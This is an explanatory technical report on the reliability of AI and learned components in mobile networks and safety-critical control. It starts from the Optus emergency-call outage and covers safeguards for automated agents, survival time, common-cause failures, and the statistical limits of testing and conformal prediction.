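Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, began a routine firewall upgrade at 12:30 a.m. on 18 September. For almost 14 hours, many calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, failed in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. About 75 percent of more than 600 emergency calls failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links two deaths to the failed calls.

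In an independent review for the Optus board, Kerry Schott found at least ten mistakes. Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia then chose and approved the wrong method for the upgrade (RNZ, 2025). Engineers shut down key equipment without first redirecting calls. The network rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

A phone that cannot place an emergency call on its own network should try a competitor's. This backup should have covered for Optus's mistake, but some phones failed to switch during the outage. Schott called the failure "most troubling" and possibly a problem for the whole industry, according to TelSoc's *News and Events*.

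Optus did not notice the failure at first because its measurements looked normal. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that chief executive Stephen Rue said the company did not specifically monitor emergency calls. Some 600 calls in 14 hours is about 43 an hour, too few to affect a national network's statistics. A separate count of failed emergency calls would probably have exposed the fault within an hour, even with fewer callers at night.

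An automated manager could easily repeat this mistake. If it measures the effect of a change by overall traffic, it will record the upgrade as a success and move on to the next site. At 1,000 sites an hour, it would reach every base station in a network the size of China Mobile's trial in five hours, much less time than Optus took to find the fault.

### Safeguards and their limits

Operators can test a change in simulation first. PACIFISTA runs each app alone in a test environment, records what it does under different conditions, and compares the records to predict conflicts. This avoids testing every combination, which soon becomes impractical because ten apps already form 45 pairs, and each pair can run at many different speeds. But the prediction assumes that an app behaves much the same when another is running, and may fail when the apps react strongly to each other. Some operators may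 prefer a digital twin, a detailed simulation of their own network. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) cautions that this approach depends heavily on the twin's performance.

Restricting an AI agent's permissions limits the damage from a bad decision. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* warns against giving agents general-purpose tools when they need only a few functions, and recommends conventional software to check and constrain what they do. An agent that cannot change the emergency-call route could still break it indirectly, for example by switching off a cell that the route depends on, so the permissions have to cover those dependencies too.

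In a staged rollout, a change reaches a few sites first and spreads only if they keep working. This works well against faults that affect ordinary traffic, but much less well for emergency calls. If the first stage covered 1 percent of the area affected in the Optus outage, someone there would make an emergency call about once every two and a quarter hours. An operator who waited 30 minutes between stages would usually have no evidence about whether such calls worked. Test calls after every change would solve most of this problem if they followed the same route as real ones.

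Automatic reversal has the same weakness, since the software must first detect that something is wrong. The controller in Agentic-V2X monitors critical traffic separately and returns to the previous policy if performance gets worse for three checks in a row. However, it compares performance with the level just before each change, so a slow decline over several policies might never trigger a reversal. Reversal also requires a working connection to the equipment. After an earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, engineers had to reboot around 100 devices at 14 locations by hand, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

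Ericsson points out that human approval is an impractical last check when a system acts faster than people can react. A person could approve a weekly software update, but not a power setting that changes twice a second. Approval can also fail when there is enough time. Optus planned its upgrade weeks ahead, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) notes that three Nokia engineers reviewed the chosen method, but it still went ahead. A reviewer who sees hundreds of sensible proposals from an AI agent may well become even less careful.

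These safeguards work best together, because each can catch some faults that the others miss. But four of the five depend on someone thinking to check emergency calls specifically. The fifth, restricted permissions, still requires someone to know which equipment those calls depend on.

### Where AI should sit in the 6G core

The core, the central part of a mobile network, identifies devices, routes their calls and connects them to other networks. A fault there can affect far more people than one in a base station. *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) reported in October that 3GPP was studying three ways to include AI in the 6G core and had not chosen one.

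The first option builds AI into the existing network functions, such as the one that manages connections. This could keep a fault within one function, but operators might find it hard to switch off the AI without losing the function. The second option puts AI in a separate domain that serves the rest of the core. This would give assessors a clear boundary to examine and operators a single place to disconnect the AI, but an error in a shared model could reach every function that uses it.

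The third option, a more agent-based architecture, is probably the most flexible and the hardest to assess, because agents can combine their tools in ways that nobody planned. Ericsson notes that engineers cannot determine every sequence of agent actions in advance, and that an error can pass from one agent to the next or stay in memory and affect later decisions. Whichever option 3GPP chooses, emergency calls would be safest if they could still connect with the AI switched off.

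## How does a communication fault become a physical accident?

A communication fault causes an accident when equipment acts on a false or outdated message, keeps moving without a message it needed, or stops where stopping is dangerous. The timing of faults matters as much as their number, because ten lost messages in a row can stop a robot or cut off a remotely driven car from its driver, while the same number spread over a day may have no effect.

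### From a wrong output to a moving machine

A learned component first produces a wrong or late output, for instance because it meets conditions missing from its training data. As a result, a message arrives late, contains false information or does not arrive. The machine's controller then follows the message, repeats the last command or stops. Someone gets hurt only if that response is wrong for the situation and a person is within the machine's reach.

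| Fault | What the machine does | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| A stop command never arrives | The robot keeps moving until its survival time runs out | The arm hits a worker before it stops |
| A steering command arrives late | The car turns too late for the bend | The car leaves its lane |
| A rebuilt image lacks a pedestrian | The remote driver keeps going | The car hits the pedestrian |
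| All control messages stop | The car brakes | Another car runs into it |

Even when a system reacts correctly to a communication fault, the reaction takes time. A robot arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 centimetres during a survival time of 30 milliseconds, before it begins to brake.

Late messages are especially dangerous in remote driving, because the driver steers by pictures of where the car was a moment ago. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds between the camera and the driver's screen, during which a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels about 1.7 metres. The car sometimes took as long as 750 milliseconds to respond to steering commands. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour.

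A communication delay can be dangerous even at low speed. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a small test vehicle crossed the edge of its lane by 15 centimetres at little more than 4 kilometres per hour, with a delay of half a second. The study's main subject, a neural-network assistance system, kept the vehicle much closer to its intended speed. A learned component can therefore also reduce the harm caused by communication delays.

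The risk of a collision can rise abruptly as delay increases. In tests reported in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a neural driving model had collision rates of 0 to 25 percent with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but 83 to 100 percent with 200 milliseconds. The delay was in the model's calculations rather than in a network, but the car still received its commands late.

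Human drivers seem to have a similar threshold, though studies disagree about where it is. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that people can generally steer when the delay from the car to the driver is below 100 milliseconds, get worse quickly beyond that, and can hardly steer at all above 500. *Digital Triplet for Developing Future Reliable 6G Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems* (Schippers, Wagner et al., 2026) cites drive tests in which performance fell sharply above a total delay of about 360 milliseconds, and reports that German law requires the vehicle to slow down immediately above 200. A link that averages 80 milliseconds but sometimes reaches 500 may well be more dangerous than one that always takes 120.

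### What survival time allows

3GPP's specification TS 22.104 sets out what industrial applications need from a 5G network. ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (2024) is the European edition. It describes how an application responds when messages stop arriving:

1. An expected message is missing, corrupted or late, and the survival time starts to run.
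2. If a good message arrives before the survival time ends, the application continues as normal, and the gap does not count against the network's availability.
3. If none arrives, the network service counts as unavailable, and the application takes action, such as an emergency shutdown.
4. When good messages return, the service is available again, but the machine may stay in its safe state until it has recovered.

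Engineers can express the survival time as a period or as a number of consecutive lost messages. The specification gives very different values for different uses:

| Application | Time between messages | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control in a process plant | 10 ms or more | none |
| Motion control | 0.5 to 2 ms | one interval |
| Robot-assisted surgery | 1 ms | one interval |
| Emergency stop on a mobile panel | 8 ms | 16 ms |
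| Process monitoring | 100 ms to 60 s | three intervals |

*Cellular, Wide-Area, and Non-Terrestrial IoT* (2021) reports that a remotely controlled harbour crane can tolerate six intervals without a message. It argues that survival time, which is how long a system can keep operating without an expected message, changes the design goal from losing few messages to avoiding long runs of losses.

An example in the specification shows how much a short survival time can help. In it, a network delivers 99.9 percent of messages, and the application can tolerate one loss but not two in a row. If losses are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.001², or one in a million, so the service is available 99.9999 percent of the time. ETSI warns that independence is often an unrealistic assumption. *Translating Cyber-Physical Control Application Requirements to Network level Parameters* (2020) simulated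 a factory with obstacles that blocked radio signals and found that assuming independence could overstate reliability.

### Why average loss hides the danger

Suppose that the robot in the hypothetical factory stops after three consecutive losses, and that each message has an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of getting lost. With 360,000 messages an hour, the expected number of unnecessary stops per hour is

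360,000 × (10⁻⁵)³ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

If the neural receiver also fails for 50 milliseconds once every 100 hours, it loses five more messages in every 36 million, but those five are consecutive, so the robot stops each time.

| | Independent losses only | With the 50 ms failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss rate | 1.000 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.014 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Stops per hour | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |
| Average time between stops | about 317,000 years | about 4 days |

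The average loss rate rises by only 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, but the robot stops 28 million times as often. An engineer who watched only the loss counter would almost certainly miss the change, because independent losses already total about 360 messages in 100 hours, and that total typically varies by about 19 either way.

The same five losses would have no effect if they were far apart. A 20-millisecond failure would also be almost harmless, since it would lose only two messages. The designer could let the robot tolerate five losses in a row and stop at the sixth, but it would then keep moving 30 milliseconds longer after a real loss of contact.

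A buyer who reads only one figure in a specification can also miss the problem. For an emergency-stop panel, ETSI lists a mean time between failures of one day and an availability of 99.999999 percent. The robot's link meets the first target, with a failure every four days. It misses the second, which allows only 3.6 milliseconds of downtime in 100 hours, because each receiver failure causes at least 20 milliseconds of downtime after the survival time has run out.

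Measuring a link's loss rate and average burst length is not enough to establish the risk of a long gap between updates. In *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a link with 20 percent loss and an average burst of 2.5 messages, and calculated the chance that an application would go 20 time slots without an update during a 60-slot mission. The usual model, fitted to those two averages, gives a risk of 0.02 percent. Other channels with the same averages have a risk of up to 14 percent.

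When an obstacle blocks the signal, a burst becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, because a long burst is a sign that the obstacle is still there. In a simulation of such blocking, the chance that a burst would continue rose from 76 to 92 percent as it went on. The usual model assumes that this chance stays constant, at 60 percent in this example, so it underestimated the risk. In a simulation of slow fading without obstacles, the same model overestimated the risk.

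Zheng and colleagues also used measurements from 171 links between low-power sensor radios. For each link, they chose the shortest survival time at which the usual model put the risk of failure at 1 percent or less. The measured risk exceeded 1 percent on 55 percent of the links, by a factor of 12 in the worst case. The excess was larger than chance could easily explain on 42 percent of the links, and on another 20 percent the real risk was clearly lower than predicted.

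These radios lost between 1 and 25 percent of their messages, far more than a factory could accept, and the study did not involve learned components. Its lesson probably applies even more strongly to learned components, because a neural receiver that fails on a particular pilot pattern will keep failing until the pattern changes, so its bursts of failures could last a long time.

The scheduler can also change which link is riskier. Zheng and colleagues compared two channels with the same loss rate and average burst length. When the sender transmitted in every slot, the first channel had more than five times the risk of the second. When it transmitted in every other slot, the second had 13 times the risk of the first. In the second channel, a brief recovery was often followed by another loss, and a sender that skipped slots could miss the recovery. A learned scheduler that spaces out transmissions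 could therefore invalidate a safety test done with a different schedule.

### When two links fail together

A second link is the standard protection against long gaps. In *Increasing Safety Levels in Human-Machine Interaction by Beyond-5G Wireless Redundancy*, Borsatti, Davoli and colleagues propose adding links automatically when a person comes close to a robot. Each link carries a copy of every message to a different base station, and only one copy needs to arrive. They say this kind of work can tolerate losing one message in 10 million, but when they wrote, 5G could only guarantee losing no more than one in 10,000. If two such links fail independently, both copies would be lost for one message in 100 million, which is within the limit.

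Borsatti and colleagues state that assumption and select only links they consider independent. But one unfamiliar signal can disable two base stations that run the same neural receiver, even if they have separate antennas, power supplies and radio paths.

Reliability engineers often describe such common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of each link's failures that also affects the other link. If each link fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

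P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. For two links that each fail with probability 10⁻³, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both links fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, the pair fails 100 times as often as it would if the links failed independently. A third link with the same receiver would hardly help, because the shared failures would disable it too. In Borsatti and colleagues' case, the two links would meet the target only if fewer than about one failure in 1,000 had a common cause.

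Putting the two links on different radio frequencies helps when a truck or an interfering transmitter blocks one band, but a model shared by both receivers can fail on both. Buying the second receiver from another supplier should help more, although two models trained on similar data could still have the same weakness. A network manager that controls both links can also make both fail, even if the receivers have nothing in common.

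### When stopping causes the accident

An unnecessary stop every four days is mainly a nuisance for the factory robot, but could be unacceptable for a car. If one in 1,000 unexpected stops led to a collision, 0.01 stops per hour would mean 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, which is 100 times the SIL 3 limit for dangerous failures.

5GAA, an industry association that promotes mobile communication for vehicles, examines such hazards in *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021). V2X means communication between a vehicle and anything around it. The paper follows the method of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ASIL A is the least strict level, and hazards that fall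 below it are classed as QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough.

| Hazard | 5GAA's possible rating |
|---|---|
| A remotely driven vehicle receives wrong or late control information, and its own sensors can check it | QM |
| The same, but its sensors have failed or become less reliable | ASIL D |
| A false emergency-brake warning makes a human driver brake hard | at least ASIL B |
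| A false warning makes the vehicle brake automatically | at least ASIL C |
| An emergency-brake warning does not arrive | QM to ASIL B |

The first two rows cover the same wrong command and the same possible accident, but their ratings are at opposite ends of the scale because the vehicle can recognise the error in only one of them. If the remote driver's command would steer the car into a wall, a car with working sensors can detect the wall and refuse the command.

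Relying on the lower rating would be risky. A remote driver may take over because the automated system cannot cope, and the sensors may then be least able to check the driver's commands. 5GAA gives the example of a command that takes the vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for. Heavy rain or snow is another possible common cause, since it might affect the cameras and some radio links at once. For direct remote control, where the driver steers and brakes, 5GAA concludes that the whole system needs ASIL D.

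5GAA rated a false brake warning as at least as dangerous as a missing one, because hard braking on a busy highway can cause a rear-end crash. A remotely driven vehicle that stops receiving commands can also cause a crash, because it may be left standing where another driver cannot avoid it.

5GAA therefore suggests two time limits for remote driving. When the first expires without a new command, the vehicle slows down, and when the second expires, it uses its own sensors to stop safely. If the second limit is longer than 50 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond failure would cause at most a brief loss of speed.

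These ratings are examples, not a complete hazard analysis. 5GAA doubts that safety engineers at different manufacturers, working separately, would assign the same levels, and its paper does not settle how to divide responsibility between them. But the dependence on working sensors is convincing whatever the exact level, because only the vehicle's sensors can detect a false command that arrives intact and on time.

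### Setting speed by a forecast of the network

A vehicle can also prepare for a weak network before reaching it. Under predictive quality of service, the network forecasts its data rate or delay and warns the vehicle of likely changes. In an example from 5GAA (2020), a remotely driven car travels at 50 kilometres per hour and sends 116 megabits per second. The network predicts a drop to 60 megabits per second, so the car slows to 30 kilometres per hour in advance and speeds up afterwards. *System Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Predictive QoS for Future Tele-Operated Driving* (2022) adds the option of a different route.

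*QoS Prediction for 5G Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) explains that how early the warning must come depends on the vehicle's speed and how hard it may brake. From 50 kilometres per hour, a gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres. An emergency stop at 10 metres per second squared takes 1.4 seconds and 10 metres, but it is unpleasant for passengers and risky if another car is close behind.

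An overly pessimistic forecast slows the journey, while an overly optimistic one lets the car enter an area with a weak connection too fast. If the car in 5GAA's example kept sending 116 megabits per second over a link that could carry only 60, data would build up in a queue. After a fifth of a second, in which the car would travel less than 3 metres, the queue alone would delay new pictures by almost 190 milliseconds, close to the German limit for the whole system. A real system would normally reduce the video quality to shorten the queue, but the driver would then have a poorer picture at the same speed.

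Engineers have found milder forms of this problem in practice. Okada, Azuma and colleagues warn in *Video Quality Control Method Based on Mobile Network Quality Measurements and Predictions* that wrong forecasts can freeze the video used to monitor vehicles remotely. Their method combines forecasts with current measurements, and in a field test the video froze 28 percent less often than with earlier methods. Total freeze time fell by only 10 percent, so the average freeze must have been about 25 percent longer. That is still an improvement, but a remote driver might cope better with several very short freezes than with one long one.

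Even the best recent results include periods of low reliability. *Predictive QoS for tele-operated driving over 5G SA networks* (2025) reports experiments in which average reliability rose from 95.7 to 99.4 percent, and the share of travel time with a success rate of at least 99.9 percent rose from 72 to more than 90 percent. If both figures are averages over travel time, at least 5 percent of transmissions still failed during the remaining time. The 99.4 percent average meets the 99 percent target that *Predictive Quality of Service (PQoS)* (2021) gives for data from the vehicle, but not its 99.999 percent target for driving commands.

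None of these results links a wrong forecast to a collision. Whether one could cause a collision depends mostly on how the vehicle uses the forecast. *QoS Prediction for 5G Connected and Automated Driving* requires that the vehicle be able to stop safely whenever it loses the link. If the vehicle always drives slowly enough to do so, a wrong forecast leads at worst to an abrupt stop, with the danger from following vehicles that 5GAA describes. But if a forecast of a good connection lets the vehicle drive faster than would be safe without the link, the predictor becomes part of the safety function and must be as dependable as the brakes.

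## Can testing show that a learned component is reliable enough?

Testing can show that a learned component meets a modest reliability target under the test conditions, but showing by testing alone that it is as dependable as a car's brakes would take thousands of years. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat reliability as dependable performance over a stated period under stated conditions, which average accuracy on a benchmark does not measure.

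### How long a test has to be

Suppose that each message has the same independent chance p of failing. The chance that n messages in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs a run so long that a component with failure rate p would survive it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

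For a failure rate of λ per hour, the same reasoning gives a failure-free test of 3/λ hours. The hypothetical stop panel sends a message every 10 milliseconds.

| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most one lost message in 100,000 | 300,000 messages, or 50 minutes |
| At most one unnecessary stop a day | 3 days |
| At most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour (SIL 2) | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |
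| At most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (SIL 3) | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |

Running 10,000 identical units in parallel would cut the last test to about four months. But a single failure raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, which would add about 2,000 years to the test of a single unit. A second failure raises it to 6.3/λ.

The very long tests are needed only where a fault in the learned component is dangerous. A black channel protects the factory from dangerous faults in its neural receiver, so the receiver only has to keep unnecessary stops rare, and a test of days or months could support the claim that it does. A predictor that lets a remotely driven car go faster than would be safe without the link has no such protection.

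### Why 50 minutes in one room proves little

The formula assumes the messages are independent, but consecutive messages from one panel cross the same room, past the same machines, with the same pilot pattern. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs can drift into, and stay in, a region where the software fails, a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions can get steadily harsher.

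Suppose that a receiver works perfectly in 99 factories out of 100 but loses one message in 100 in the remaining one. Its average loss is 10⁻⁴, ten times the target in the first row of the table above. The chance of discovering this with 300,000 messages depends on how many factories they come from:

| Factories tested | Messages in each | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 1% |
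| 30 | 10,000 | 26% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 95% |

Testing a component for ten seconds in each of 300 factories is thus far better than testing it for 50 minutes in one. The environment also includes the radio settings. Elnashar found a failure with three pilot symbols per slot that tests with one or two would not have revealed, however many messages were sent.

Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but can lead to overconfident claims. In some of their scenarios, a test with no failures justified less confidence than a test with a few. This is probably because a system with rare but long bursts of failures would also produce long runs without failures, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster.

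Test records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records only that four failures occurred, an assessor can't tell how many were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For a radio link, the log should probably separate lost, late and wrongly accepted messages, and record the software version and conditions for each.

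### Choosing a data rate for an unknown channel

Researchers on ultra-reliable wireless links faced this problem before neural receivers became common. In *A Statistical Learning Approach to Ultra-Reliable Low Latency Communication*, Angjelichinoski, Trillingsgaard and Popovski (2018) argue that an error rate such as 10⁻⁹ is meaningful only relative to a statistical model of the channel, and engineers usually have to learn that model from measurements. They studied the simplest case, in which a sender measures the channel's strength n times and then picks a data rate at which transmission should fail with probability at most ε.

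If the sender assumes nothing about the channel's distribution, the most cautious rate it can base on n measurements is the one the weakest measured channel would have supported. The next channel is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being weaker than all the others. Keeping that chance to 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999 independent measurements. With fewer, only a rate of zero is guaranteed to meet that limit.

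This guarantee is an average over all the sets of measurements the sender might take, which suits a vehicle that measures again before each transmission. In a factory, the sender may measure once and use the result for months, so an unlucky set would do lasting harm. Angjelichinoski and colleagues propose a second guarantee, which limits the chance of an unlucky set. If that limit is 5 percent, the requirement is again (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means about 300,000 measurements for ε = 10⁻⁵.

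Assuming a standard formula for the channel requires far fewer measurements, but the formula may be wrong. One common choice, Rayleigh fading, describes a signal made up of many reflections with no direct path. In a channel with much deeper fades, a sender that assumes Rayleigh fading and aims for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would fail about 2.5 times in 1,000, or 250 times the target, according to Angjelichinoski and colleagues' approximation. More measurements would hardly help. If the channel has a strong direct path, the same assumption is safe but wastes capacity.

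Extreme value theory fits a simple curve to only the weakest measurements, since only deep fades cause failures, and extends the curve to fades too rare to appear in the data. This requires fewer samples than a method that assumes nothing, but doesn't provide the strict guarantee. *Incorporation of Confidence Interval into Rate Selection* (2024) adds a confidence interval to the resulting data rate, so the sender can allow for the uncertainty in the curve.

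These methods treat a weak channel as the only cause of failure. A learned receiver can also fail on a strong signal, as Elnashar's did, and a curve fitted to weak signals cannot predict those failures.

### The limits of testing very dependable software

The classic argument about such limits concerns ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

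t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A component that runs for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another thousand without failure. An observer with strong evidence from other sources can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on that evidence. If the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer must essentially have believed before the test that the component met the requirement.

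Littlewood and Strigini examined where such a belief might come from and found each source too weak. If a company's method has succeeded on all of n past projects, the estimated chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still about 8 percent. Having two teams write separate versions helps less than one might expect, because both teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one system they analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

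They advised designing systems so that no software has to be that dependable. They noted that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never assumed a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

Faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing possible, as Littlewood and Strigini accepted in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the program that judges whether each output is right. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit, since what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that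 way.

### What retraining does to earlier evidence

A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini concluded that confidence in the repaired program requires a new period of failure-free running. The same applies to a learned component after retraining. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same software version as the claim. It describes reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learned component as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what changed.

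A supplier that retrains its receiver every week can collect at most 168 hours per unit for each version, so it would need about 180,000 units to reach 30 million hours before the next update. A receiver that keeps learning in service, like the one Obeed and Jian tested, has no fixed version, so the evidence would have to concern the learning procedure instead of any one set of weights.

Some evidence from testing an earlier version may be reusable after a change. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that allow this if the assessor can justify some confidence that the new version is no worse. That confidence is harder to justify after retraining than after a small correction to written code.

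### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It accepts that the model makes mistakes and adds a margin of error wide enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, applied it to a neural network that decides which of eight possible symbols a radio has sent. The network outputs a set of symbols instead of a single one. The steps are:

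1. Engineers train the network and set aside N further examples whose right answers they know, called the calibration set.
2. For each of these examples, they calculate a score that is high when the network gave the right answer a low probability.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error rate they will accept.
4. For each new signal, the network outputs every symbol whose score is at or below the threshold.

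With 99 calibration examples and α = 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 percent probability of falling within the first 90. This holds even if the network is poor, though the sets are then larger. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, sets based on the network's own probabilities missed the 90 percent target when training data were scarce, while the conformal sets met it.

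The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Independent examples from the same conditions meet this requirement. It generally fails when the calibration data come from one factory and the new signals from another, or when someone moves a large machine after the calibration data are recorded.

A low error rate also requires a large calibration set. At α = 10⁻⁵, the position (1 − α)(N + 1) lies beyond the end of the list unless N is at least 99,999. With fewer examples, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible symbol, so it always includes the right one but gives the receiver no information. The same minimum applies to the cautious data rate above, because both arguments use the rank of one new value among N + 1.

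### One experiment with predicted channels

*TRACE-CRC* (Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) tested several conformal methods on simulated channels for users moving at 30 to 120 kilometres per hour. A trained model received 10 snapshots of a channel and predicted the next 20, which covered about two thirds of a millisecond. Each method put a margin of error around every predicted snapshot. The researchers used 300 channel sequences to set the margins and 700 to test them, with a target of 90 percent.

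| Method | Single snapshots within the margin | Sequences with all 20 within the margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate margin for each step | 87.2% | 71.0% | 10.7 |
| Allowed error divided among the 20 steps | 99.3% | 96.8% | 20.0 |
| TRACE-CRC | 97.8% | 93.3% | 13.6 |

The first method came close to the target for single snapshots, but 29 percent of sequences contained at least one snapshot outside its margin. The 29 percent figure is the relevant one for a base station that plans transmissions over the whole sequence. TRACE-CRC, the researchers' own method, fits the margins to the way errors grow over time and treats easy and difficult sequences separately. It then tests a range of margin multipliers on further data and uses the smallest one that passes. It met the target with margins about a third narrower than those in the second row.

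The 87.2 percent is consistent with the theory because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and with 300 sequences, the result from a single set can easily fall two or three percentage points short. Rezaei and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers in the predictor but kept the same calibration set, so they did not measure how much the result depends on that set.

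They also point out that the sequences are exchangeable but the snapshots within a sequence are not. An engineer who wanted an error rate of 10⁻⁵ for whole sequences would therefore need at least 99,999 sequences, however many snapshots each contained. In this experiment, the calibration and test sequences were exchangeable by design because they came from the same simulator, but this would not be guaranteed at a real site.

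### Good coverage on average, none when it matters

Suppose a forklift blocks the panel's signal 1 percent of the time. A conformal method with a 99 percent target could be right whenever the path is clear and wrong whenever the forklift is in the way, and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, but the worker needs the method to be right during the blockage.

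Engineers can calibrate separately for blocked and clear paths, but each group then needs its own calibration set. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, the set for blocked paths alone needs 99,999 examples. Separate calibration also works only for conditions that engineers have thought to separate.

A set of possible answers is useful only if the system has a rule for acting on it. If the set for a stop message contained both "stop" and "keep moving", the safe response would be to stop. Other decisions limit the size of the set, for instance when a base station can try only four beams. For such cases, *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) reverses the procedure by fixing the set to suit the operational need and then calculating its error rate.

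Related methods apply to a component's settings as well as its predictions. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) describes how a controller can choose settings for a learned scheduler. The controller measures the delay that each candidate setting produces and treats the setting as unreliable unless there is strong evidence otherwise. The test has to be stricter when there are more candidates, because an unreliable one is more likely to pass by luck. In the paper's example, the ordinary version of this method could not certify any setting for delays below 7 milliseconds, but a version that dropped poor candidates early could do so with the same amount of data.

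### When the channel keeps changing

Online conformal prediction does not need exchangeable data. It adjusts the margin after every prediction, according to the rule

θ_new = θ_old + γ(e − α)

where θ controls the width of the margin, γ is the step size, and e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With Cohen and colleagues' settings of γ = 0.03 and α = 0.1, a miss raises θ by 0.027 and a correct prediction lowers it by 0.003. Nine correct predictions therefore cancel out one miss.

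They tested this on two recorded series of radio signal strength. The uncorrected predictor missed the 90 percent target on both, while the online method reached it with intervals only about 8 percent wider. In *Distribution-Free Adaptive Modulation and Coding via Online Conformal Inference under Non-Stationary Fading*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues used a similar method to choose how densely to pack bits into a signal. In simulations at speeds from 3 to 500 kilometres per hour, the miss rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its 10 percent target.

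The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Ten misses in a row followed by 999,990 correct predictions give a miss rate of exactly 10⁻⁵, but if each miss caused a message to be lost, a robot that stops after three consecutive losses would still stop. The method also reacts only after a miss, and it needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. At a target of 10⁻⁵, there would be about one miss in 100,000 predictions, which provides very little feedback. The method is good for keeping a scheduler's ordinary performance steady, but it gives little support for claims about rare dangerous failures.

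### Simulated tests and digital twins

A simulator can provide the variety that a field test lacks, such as thousands of factory layouts, speeds and pilot patterns. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes drawing test cases at random from a statistical model of the conditions the system will face, so that common and rare conditions appear in realistic proportions. Because real test data with known right answers are slow to collect, the paper recommends adding simulated cases. Its sample-size formula requires about 38 million cases to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to within 10 percent, compared with 300,000 failure-free cases to put an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ on the rate.

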